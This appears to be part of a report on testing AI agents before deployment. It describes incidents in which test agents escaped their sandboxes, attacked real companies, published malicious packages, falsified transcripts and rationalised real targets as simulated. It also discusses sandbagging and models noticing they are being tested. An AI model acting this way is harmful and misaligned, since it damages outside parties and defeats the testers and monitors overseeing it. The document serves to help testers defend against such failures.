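OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor each other. But the agents could install software from an internal store that had internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited unknown flaws in the store to get online, and also used it as a message board. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*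 (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public details.

Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

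OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing. It did not learn of the July breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

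OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. An outside partner had built all the tests, in which each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic assumed that the test machines had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts. The machines did have access, because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

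| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
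| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. By September, it judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep going. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that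 a test has gone outside its boundaries.

Giving a model internet access on purpose can also be risky. When AISI did this in a test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Milder problems have come up outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything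 destructive, but not filling in forms. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A bank's dispute agent is more likely to cause an accident like the police tip than to start hacking. In that kind of accident, an agent uses an ordinary tool that nobody realised could affect the real world. The bank has little reason to expect hacking, because nobody will have told the agent to break into anything and it will normally run with the provider's safeguards on. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

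### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using in 2003. The failure had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how quickly untested software can do damage in a live market.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated. According to its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the old code was still on Knight's servers. The old code sent out a customer's order in pieces and counted the shares traded, so that it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new software in stages, reusing the switch that had once turned on the old code. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

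When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which no longer stopped sending orders when it should have. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight lacked several simple checks. It did not compare the orders leaving this system with the orders entering it. The account where unwanted shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Staff watched positions on a screen that raised no alerts and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails had pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. It paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

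Installing the software gradually did not protect Knight, because nobody confirmed what was running on each server. An AI agent can also go live with tools left over from testing. If testers gave the dispute agent a bulk-refund tool to see what it could do, someone needs to confirm that the live version doesn't have it.

### Precautions

Someone who did not build the test environment should check that it is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its models' hacking skills to allow only a connection to the model by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. The testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision. A bank's network team could try to reach the live ledger, the email server and a public website from inside the test copy. The team should examine the permitted connections just as carefully,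 since OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still got out through a service that the sandbox allowed.

The test copy should contain nothing worth stealing. Its passwords should open only test systems, and its money should exist only in a test ledger. In the Anthropic case, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The bank could also plant a fake password for the live ledger that gives no access and sets off an alarm when anyone tries it.

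The wording of the agent's instructions can help a little. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds the second statement false may doubt whether anything it sees is real. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which may omit an action such as submitting a police form. Testers should also confirm that each task is possible and that the agent can pass a case to staff during the test.

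Limits should stop the system automatically. Software outside the dispute agent could compare outgoing credits with incoming complaints and halt the agent as soon as one complaint produces two credits. Knight had no such comparison, and here it would also catch claim-splitting.

Testers need a full log that the agent cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A bank should therefore record every tool request and network connection on a separate system. Monitors should judge what the agent does as well as its stated reasons. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

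The bank should agree terms with the provider before testing starts. The terms should cover which safeguards are on, which attacks the bank may try, how long the provider keeps the test data, and who must tell whom if something gets out. They should also name who checks the isolation, so that neither side assumes the other has done it. The provider's automatic checks might mistake a red team for real criminals and suspend its account, so the tests should run on a separate account from the live agent.

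Finally, one named person on each shift should be able to halt the test without asking anyone. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would be quick enough for the dispute agent's trial, which can pay out only £1,000 a day. At Knight's rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million, so a live trading system needs an automatic stop, and a person should decide only whether to restart it. Halting the dispute agent leaves its open cases unattended, so staff must be ready to take them over before any deadlines pass.

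### Laws that still apply during a test

Replay and shadow mode use real people's data, so data-protection law applies in full. Under UK law, the bank needs a lawful basis for using customers' files in tests, and should use no more of them than it needs. The law still applies when names are replaced with codes if the bank can link the codes back to people. Personal details are especially hard to remove from free text, because a customer disputing a cancelled holiday may mention being in hospital. If the provider processes the files for the bank, the two need a contract that limits what the provider may do with them. The card industry's security standard also bars real card numbers from test systems, unless those systems have the same protection as live ones.

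Market-abuse law makes no exception for experiments. UK rules prohibit orders that are likely to give a false signal about the supply, demand or price of a share, and in a civil case the regulator does not have to prove intent. According to the SEC, Knight's unintended orders broke US rules on short selling and market access. They also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices. A firm should therefore test for spoofing only in a simulated market. Fake news used to test a trading agent must stay inside the test feed, because publishing it could be market manipulation. Tests of insider trading should use invented companies, because a genuine tip would pass inside information to the testers and perhaps to the provider.

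Computer-misuse law restricts whom the red team may attack. In the UK, it is an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The bank can authorise attacks on its own systems, but it needs separate permission from its cloud host, software suppliers and the card network to attack theirs. It is less clear how courts would apply the law to an agent that strays outside a test, because the offence depends on what a person knew. If the bank honestly but wrongly believed the test was isolated, it might not have committed a crime, although the victim could still sue. If the bank kept the test running after an alert, it would find it much harder to call the intrusion a mistake.

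## How much testing is enough, and when can its results be trusted?

A firm has tested an AI system enough when another round of tests would cost more than the losses it is likely to prevent. To judge that, the firm needs to know how often the system could still fail despite the tests it has passed, and whether it behaves the same way in tests as it will in real use.

### What a clean result rules out

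Suppose the invented dispute agent gets through 3,000 test cases without a serious failure. It may have no serious faults, or it may have a rare one that never came up. If the agent fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance that n cases in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

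(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%, so a bank handling 100,000 disputes a year could still have up to 100 failures a year. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one run fails, the 95% bound is about 4.7 ÷ n. Once engineers repair the fault, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different system.

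Ruling out rare faults takes many runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should ask for at least 915 clean runs if an unsafe model would do harm in 1% of cases, and at least 92,097 if it would do harm in 0.01%. Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs. For a rate of one in 100,000, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about ten million random cases to get within roughly 10% of the true figure. The paper recommends concentrating on the kinds of case where failures cluster.

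When the mix of test cases differs from the mix in live use, testers have to adjust the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to weight each kind of case by how common it is in live use. Suppose the dispute agent fails in 10 of 500 foreign-currency tests and 1 of 500 domestic ones. The raw failure rate is 1.1%, but if only 5% of live disputes involve foreign currency, the expected live rate is about 0.29%.

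Breaking results down also shows where the evidence is limited. If only 100 of the 3,000 clean runs involved foreign currency, the upper bound on the failure rate for those disputes is 3%.

### Why 3,000 runs may count as only 545

Test cases are rarely independent. Testers often write a few hundred templates and then vary the names, amounts and wording. An agent that correctly handles one claim for a broken vase will probably handle nine near-copies of it, so the copies add little information. Suppose each template has m variants, and the results for variants of the same template have a correlation of ρ. Then n runs are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

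effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 templates with 10 variants each, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between variants | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the bank can rule out only failure rates above about 0.55%, or 550 failures a year instead of 100. Writing twenty variants per template would double the bill but raise the effective number of runs only from 545 to 571. With 600 templates and five variants of each, the bank would still pay for 3,000 runs, but the effective number would rise to 1,000.

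Overlap on this scale occurs in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured it for Anthropic models on three public tests. Allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on a reading test with several questions per passage, by 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into many languages, and by only 1.10 on another reading test. When the standard error triples, the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. Yet most published scores still come without a margin of error, according to *evalci* (2026).

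The correction is rougher when no run has failed. The bank can't measure the correlation from such a result, so it has to use a figure from a similar test in which some runs did fail. The formula also describes the precision of an average, which doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows this with two sets of tasks that have the same average success rate and the same correlation. With unlimited attempts, a system would eventually succeed on every task in one set but on only 53% of the tasks in the other.

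US health statisticians face the same difficulty. For survey percentages, the CDC, the national public-health agency, uses an interval that accounts for the effective sample size. When a survey finds no cases, the rule is to use the raw sample size and have an expert review the result, according to a presentation published by the FCSM, a committee of government statisticians. For a bank, the raw size is the optimistic choice, and the cautious one is to count only the 300 templates, which gives a bound of 1%. A good test report would give both bounds and state the correlation assumed for any figure between them.

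### Attackers who choose their cases

The rule of three assumes that live cases come from the same pool as the test cases. That is roughly true of honest customers but not of fraudsters, who choose what to submit, learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works.

Suppose one message in 10,000 has a wording that makes the dispute agent pay an invalid claim. A test of 3,000 random messages has a 74% chance of missing it. If customers use the wording only by chance, the agent makes about ten wrong payments a year, but if a fraudster finds it and posts it in a forum, the agent could make ten in one morning. The bank's measured failure rate would then no longer apply, because the incoming messages would differ from the ones it tested.

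A test of how well a model resists attack should allow the attacker a fixed number of attempts and report whether any succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for one set of jailbreaks, counting the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts. For instructions hidden in documents, it instead reports the average share of attempts that GPT-6 Astra resisted, which was 99.79%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 0.88). A bank can repeat this calculation with its own limits. If it locks an account after five suspicious documents, the chance per account falls to about 1%, although a fraudster may have many accounts.

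### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

An attack that fails once may still work one time in 50. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such attacks to predict failures that a small test would probably not show.

The method first estimates how likely each test message is to produce the bad behavior, for example by sending it many times. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale. If p is the probability for the worst message, a straight line on this scale means that −ln(p) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

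Suppose the bank sends the dispute agent 1,000 pushy messages, 100 times each. The worst message gets the agent to split a claim 5% of the time, and the tenth-worst 1% of the time. The tenth-worst of 1,000 is a fair stand-in for the worst of 100. Between the two, −ln(p) falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Applying that factor twice more gives the forecasts:

| Number of pushy messages | How often the worst one works |
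|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 5% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 14% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 28% (forecast) |

No message in the test worked more than one time in 20, but among 100,000 the bank should expect one that works more than a quarter of the time. At an assumed 40 cents a run, the test would cost $40,000. (This example uses two points to keep the arithmetic short. Jones and colleagues fit all ten.)

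The researchers' main experiment used AI-written requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

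With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. Even that range is still useful to a bank deciding whether to add a limit in code before it opens the agent to everyone. But the models date from 2024, and the forecasts assume that live messages resemble the test messages and that attackers do not adapt, so they can't account for new attacks that fraudsters invent.

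### When another round of testing pays

No number of runs brings the bound to zero, so the bank has to decide when to stop. It can compare the cost of another round with the round's expected value:

value of a round = chance that a flaw exists × chance that the round finds it × loss avoided

In this example, which uses invented figures, a bank estimates before launch that its agent has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost £10 million. A round of testing costs £0.4 million and has a 70% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. Ignoring the cost of repairs, the first round is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × £10 million, or £1.4 million, which is £1 million more than it costs.

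Suppose the first round of testing finds nothing. Out of 100 agents like this one, 20 would have the flaw, and the test would miss it in 6 of them. The other 80 would also pass, so 6 of the 86 passing agents would be flawed, and the chance that this agent is flawed falls to about 7%. The bank expects a second round to find only half of the remaining flaws, because the first has already ruled out the obvious ones. The second round is therefore worth 0.07 × 0.5 × £10 million, or £0.35 million, which is less than it costs.

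If the flaw would cost £50 million, the second round does pay. The bank would in fact stop only after the fourth, if every round after the first finds half of what is left:

| Round | Chance of a flaw beforehand | Value if the flaw costs £10 million | Value if it costs £50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £1.40 million | £7.00 million |
| 2 | 7.0% | £0.35 million | £1.74 million |
| 3 | 3.6% | £0.18 million | £0.90 million |
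| 4 | 1.8% | £0.09 million | £0.46 million |
| 5 | 0.9% | £0.05 million | £0.23 million |

A small change in the starting probability can reverse the close calls here. If the bank had started from 23% instead of 20%, the second round would have been worthwhile even at £10 million, and nobody knows such a probability to within three percentage points. The calculation is more useful for spotting rounds that are clearly worthwhile or clearly wasteful.

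The bank can at least measure how good its testers are. An engineer outside the red team could plant ten known faults in the test copy and count how many the team finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so if the team finds seven of the ten, it probably finds less than 70% of real faults.

The loss estimate should include what customers and other firms would lose, or the bank will stop testing too early. A test is worth nothing if the bank would launch the model whatever the results. A cheap limit in code may also be better value than more testing, since a cap that reduced the possible loss from £10 million to £1 million would make even the first round of testing worth only £0.14 million.

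Testers can apply similar reasoning case by case. *AdaStop* (2026) stops when the estimated fault rate falls below the cost of checking one case divided by the value of finding one fault. If a check costs £2 and a fault is worth £1,000, the threshold is 0.2%. A more cautious variant stops only when an upper bound on the rate is below the threshold, which takes about 1,500 runs without a fault by the rule of three. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping early on well-understood cases to free money for rare and dangerous ones. The savings can be large, because a single task in some agent tests uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing.

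### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. It may not, because leading models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

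Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores may overstate how often models notice a test unprompted. But models also show signs of noticing unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of models' internal workings that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did.

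None of this evidence comes from banking, but a bank's test cases may be just as easy to spot. For example, reserved email addresses and phone numbers set aside for television may reveal that a case is a test.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognizes a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another 2025 finding that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

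A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is real. AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated hacking exercises, but could not yet tell how much of this happened because the model suspected a simulation. If a model recognizes a test, its measured failure rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

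A bank's simplest correction is to exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test. If that happens in 41% of the dispute agent's 3,000 clean runs, 1,770 remain and the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. Even 0.17% is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Using real cases is a better remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce a new final turn for each, while another model imitated the tools. A judge shown both versions side by side mistook the new one for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A bank could similarly start the dispute agent from the middle of real past cases. It could also compare error rates between invented cases and shadow mode. If false notes appear in shadow mode but never in the invented cases, the bank should stop relying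 on the invented cases.

### Models that hold back

Some models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and that monitors built to detect it did not always do so. The finding does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, and a bank has no particular reason to expect its dispute agent to hide what it can do. But the possibility matters a great deal if a bank wants to show that an agent cannot do something, such as find a way round a payment limit, because 3,000 failed attempts would put the success rate below 0.1% only if the model was trying.

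A model that fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind may be underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a way to check whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. The others had harmless quirks, such as switching languages. A second team then had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests. A large bank could run a small version of this exercise by secretly instructing one copy of its agent to do badly at foreign-currency disputes.

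### Leaked questions

Leaked questions make a clean result less reliable, just as they inflate a public score. If 1,000 of the dispute agent's 3,000 cases came from public collections, the bank should count only the other 2,000, which raises the bound to 0.15%. Similarly, Astra might have learned about old software flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a hacking test using flaws from June to August 2026.

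A bank can also leak its own test questions, because its provider might train on them unless the contract forbids it. The bank should stop counting a test case once anyone has used it to improve the agent.

### Unreliable AI graders

With thousands of runs to grade, most firms will use an AI model as the grader. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). The grader in BankerToolBench missed 19% of the failures that bankers marked, so s was 0.81. With that value, 3,000 independent clean runs give a bound of 0.12%, and the 545 effective runs give 0.68%.

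False alarms can outnumber real failures, as they did with guard models. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, and a grader flags 90% of those failures and 1% of the good runs, more than half of its flags will be false. People should check every flag before anyone reports a failure rate. They should also check a random sample of the passes, which is the only way to estimate s.

Graders are also inconsistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that about 5% of verdicts typically change when a Claude or Gemini judge marks the same answer again, and TraderBench found much larger differences between judges. Averaging several verdicts removes only some of this noise. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers simulated averaging up to 500 rounds of AI readings and never reached the reliability they had required in advance. In a third of the groups, the scores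 were exactly tied, so more repetition could not rank them. Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Silent updates and retests

The count of clean runs also restarts at zero when the provider updates the model without announcing it. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

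A request may even go to a different model. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, certain flagged prompts in Anthropic's coding tool went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to see which model they had tested. A bank should record the model version with every answer and ask in its contract for notice of changes.

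A firm can also run a small, fixed set of cases every night. If an update makes the agent fail 5% of cases it used to pass, 100 nightly cases have a 99% chance of including at least one of those failures. If the update affects only 0.5% of cases, the chance is 39%. A nightly check quickly catches changes that affect many cases, but it can't replace a full retest.

In a full retest, both versions should face the same cases. Suppose the old version passes 180 of 200 disputes and the new one passes 170. A bank that compares only the totals might dismiss the drop, because a gap that large would arise by luck about 13% of the time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose the new version fails 14 disputes that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. A split that uneven would occur by luck only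 about 3% of the time, so the bank has good reason to delay the update.

How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model version, or the results of the nightly check | The full set of tests, on the old and new versions if both are available |
| A tool, permission or payment limit | Attacks that use the change, plus a batch of ordinary cases |
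| The agent's instructions or targets | Tests of rule-breaking under pressure, plus the fixed cases |
| The mix of live cases, for example after an airline collapses | New cases of the kind that has become common, with fresh weights for the old results |
| A failure in service, or a newly published attack | That failure or attack, with variants |
| Nothing that the bank knows of | A fresh sample on a set date |

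*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also recommends turning every failure in service into a permanent test case, with personal details removed. This stops old faults from returning unnoticed. But when the bank calculates the bound, it should leave these cases out of n, along with any others that engineers have used to improve the agent.

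## What can only be tested across many firms at once?

Some failures appear only when many firms' AI systems act at the same time, so no firm can find them by testing its own systems. Trading agents may all sell on the same news. A faulty update may reach every bank that rents the same model, or criminals may use powerful AI to attack a supplier that dozens of banks share. A regulator has to test for these failures across firms, or the firms have to test for them together.

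### How sound systems fail together

Suppose 40 banks each run a trading agent that may sell up to £25 million of bonds an hour. Every bank has checked that the market can absorb a sale of that size. If all 40 agents sell the maximum in the same hour, they offer £1 billion of bonds to buyers who may want only £300 million. Each bank ran its own test correctly but assumed that the other 39 would carry on as normal.

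How much this matters depends on how closely the agents' trades are related. If each of N agents has orders that vary by a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two agents is ρ, then:

standard deviation of total orders = σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If the trades of 40 agents are uncorrelated, many of the purchases and sales cancel out, and the standard deviation of their total net purchases is about 6.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation for one agent. If the correlation between each pair of agents, ρ, is 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 28.6σ, about four and a half times as much. A bank can measure σ by testing its own agent, but it needs other firms' data to find ρ.

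Similar models are one reason ρ can be high. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.7 under the formula for effective test runs. They also cite a study of eight language models whose share-price predictions tended to move together. A bank that picks a different model from its rivals may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

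Agents can also act alike because they read the same documents. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested this with agents that look up documents before they trade. All the agents saw the same market data, had the same cautious risk limits and could not communicate. The researchers varied only the share of documents the agents had in common, and found that shared documents led to herding. Many trading firms already subscribe to the same few news services.

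Shared providers can cause trouble outside financial markets. If an update makes the invented dispute agent reject valid claims, the bank can switch it off and hire temporary staff. But if 30 banks rent the same model, all 30 may call the same staffing agency that morning. Each bank's fallback plan would have worked if the others hadn't needed staff too. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers.

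### A market simulation, step by step

Researchers build artificial markets to see how trading agents affect each other. A small one might have 40 portfolio managers run by language models, 40 traders that follow fixed rules, some traders that buy and sell at random, and a market maker, which always quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. Each portfolio manager starts with cash, shares and a goal, such as beating an index without losing more than 10% in a month. Researchers have to choose the goal carefully, because a loss limit can force an agent to sell just after prices have fallen.

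Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, describes open-source software for such a market. Its agents have different strategies, information and starting wealth, and submit orders in a fixed format that the software can carry out. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models into a classic laboratory market with six traders and fifty rounds, and found that different models behaved very differently. A simulation with only one model is therefore a poor substitute for a market that contains several.

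In each round, the agents see the latest price, the news and their own holdings, and then place orders. Lopez-Lira's software matches buyers with sellers in an order book, as an exchange would, and may fill only part of an order. Simpler simulations instead move the price in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

The testers first run the market many times without a shock to learn how it normally behaves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents. TwinMarket reproduced two features of real markets. Extreme price moves were more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods came in clusters. Even a simulation that reproduces these features, as a credible one should, may be wrong about how agents behave in a crisis.

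To create the shock, the testers might send every agent a report that a large bank has lost £2 billion. They could repeat the run with 10%, 50% and 90% of the portfolio managers using the same model, keeping everything else the same, to see how much the shared model adds to the fall.

A standard measure of correlated trading comes from the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny:

H = |b − p| − A

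Here b is the share of active traders who bought a stock, p is the average share of buyers across all stocks in the same period, and A is the gap between b and p that chance alone would produce. With no herding, H would average zero. Suppose 6 of 40 agents buy a stock and 34 sell it, while p is 50%. The gap between b and p is 0.35 and A is about 0.06, so H is about 0.29.

This measure can miss the event that worries regulators. If the agents sell every stock at once, p falls to 15% along with b, and H shows no herding. The testers can avoid this by taking p from the runs without a shock. They should also record how far prices fell and how long they took to recover.

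Another comparison shows whether the agents' reactions to each other caused the damage. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) compared simulated traders that copy the crowd with traders following an equally strong signal that their own trades could not affect. The simulated market came under stress when many traders copied and each copied strongly. This result held when the researchers changed the copying rule and when they varied the period over which traders watched the crowd by a factor of 16. Because the traders followed simple rules, the experiment shows how much copying a market can withstand, but not how much language models would copy.

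### When the same agent calms one market and shakes another

Correlated agents can make a market work better. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gradually replaced traders that acted at random with language models. As the models' share of the market grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value for all three model families. The models spotted mispricing and traded against it. Despite its title, the paper concludes from this experiment that correlated behavior need not destabilise a market.

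A simplified version of that market shows when it would. Let g be the gap between the asset's true value and its price. Each of N agents orders λ shares for every £1 of gap, and each share ordered moves the price by δ. After one round:

new gap = g × (1 − N × λ × δ)

Suppose λ is 10 shares and δ is £0.001:

| Number of identical agents | The gap is multiplied each round by | What happens to the price |
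|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | It moves steadily towards the true value |
| 150 | −0.5 | It overshoots, then settles |
| 250 | −1.5 | It swings more widely each round |

A bank that tested its agent alone would measure the same λ in all three cases, so it could not tell a calm market from an unstable one. Even the 40 agents in the top row would make prices swing ever more widely if buyers withdrew in a panic and δ rose sixfold. Real markets have some protection because traders act at different speeds, face position limits, and can profit by betting against the swings.

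The calculation also assumes the agents know the true value. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation in which language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

An agent's own losses can also be a misleading guide to stress in the whole market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models a trader that sells a fixed fraction of its maximum position each time the price falls. If the fraction is a quarter, a spell of heavy losses can last at most four rounds, because the trader then has nothing left to sell. Its owner would see frequent but brief losses, which most risk managers would accept. But in the same model, more herding makes stress in the whole market last longer.

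### Do language models follow the crowd?

People sometimes ignore what they know and copy others, which can be sensible. Suppose each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Your tip is to sell, but the two traders before you followed their own tips and bought. If the price has not moved, their tips outweigh yours, and there is a 70% chance that buying is right. So you buy, and the next trader learns nothing from your decision. Economists call this an informational cascade, and it can lead a whole crowd to the wrong decision if the first two tips are wrong.

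US Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Traders act one after another, and each sees a private signal, the current price and the earlier trades. In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so a trader should always follow the private signal. In another, the market maker is unsure whether there is any news, so the price adjusts too slowly and copying earlier traders can be the better choice.

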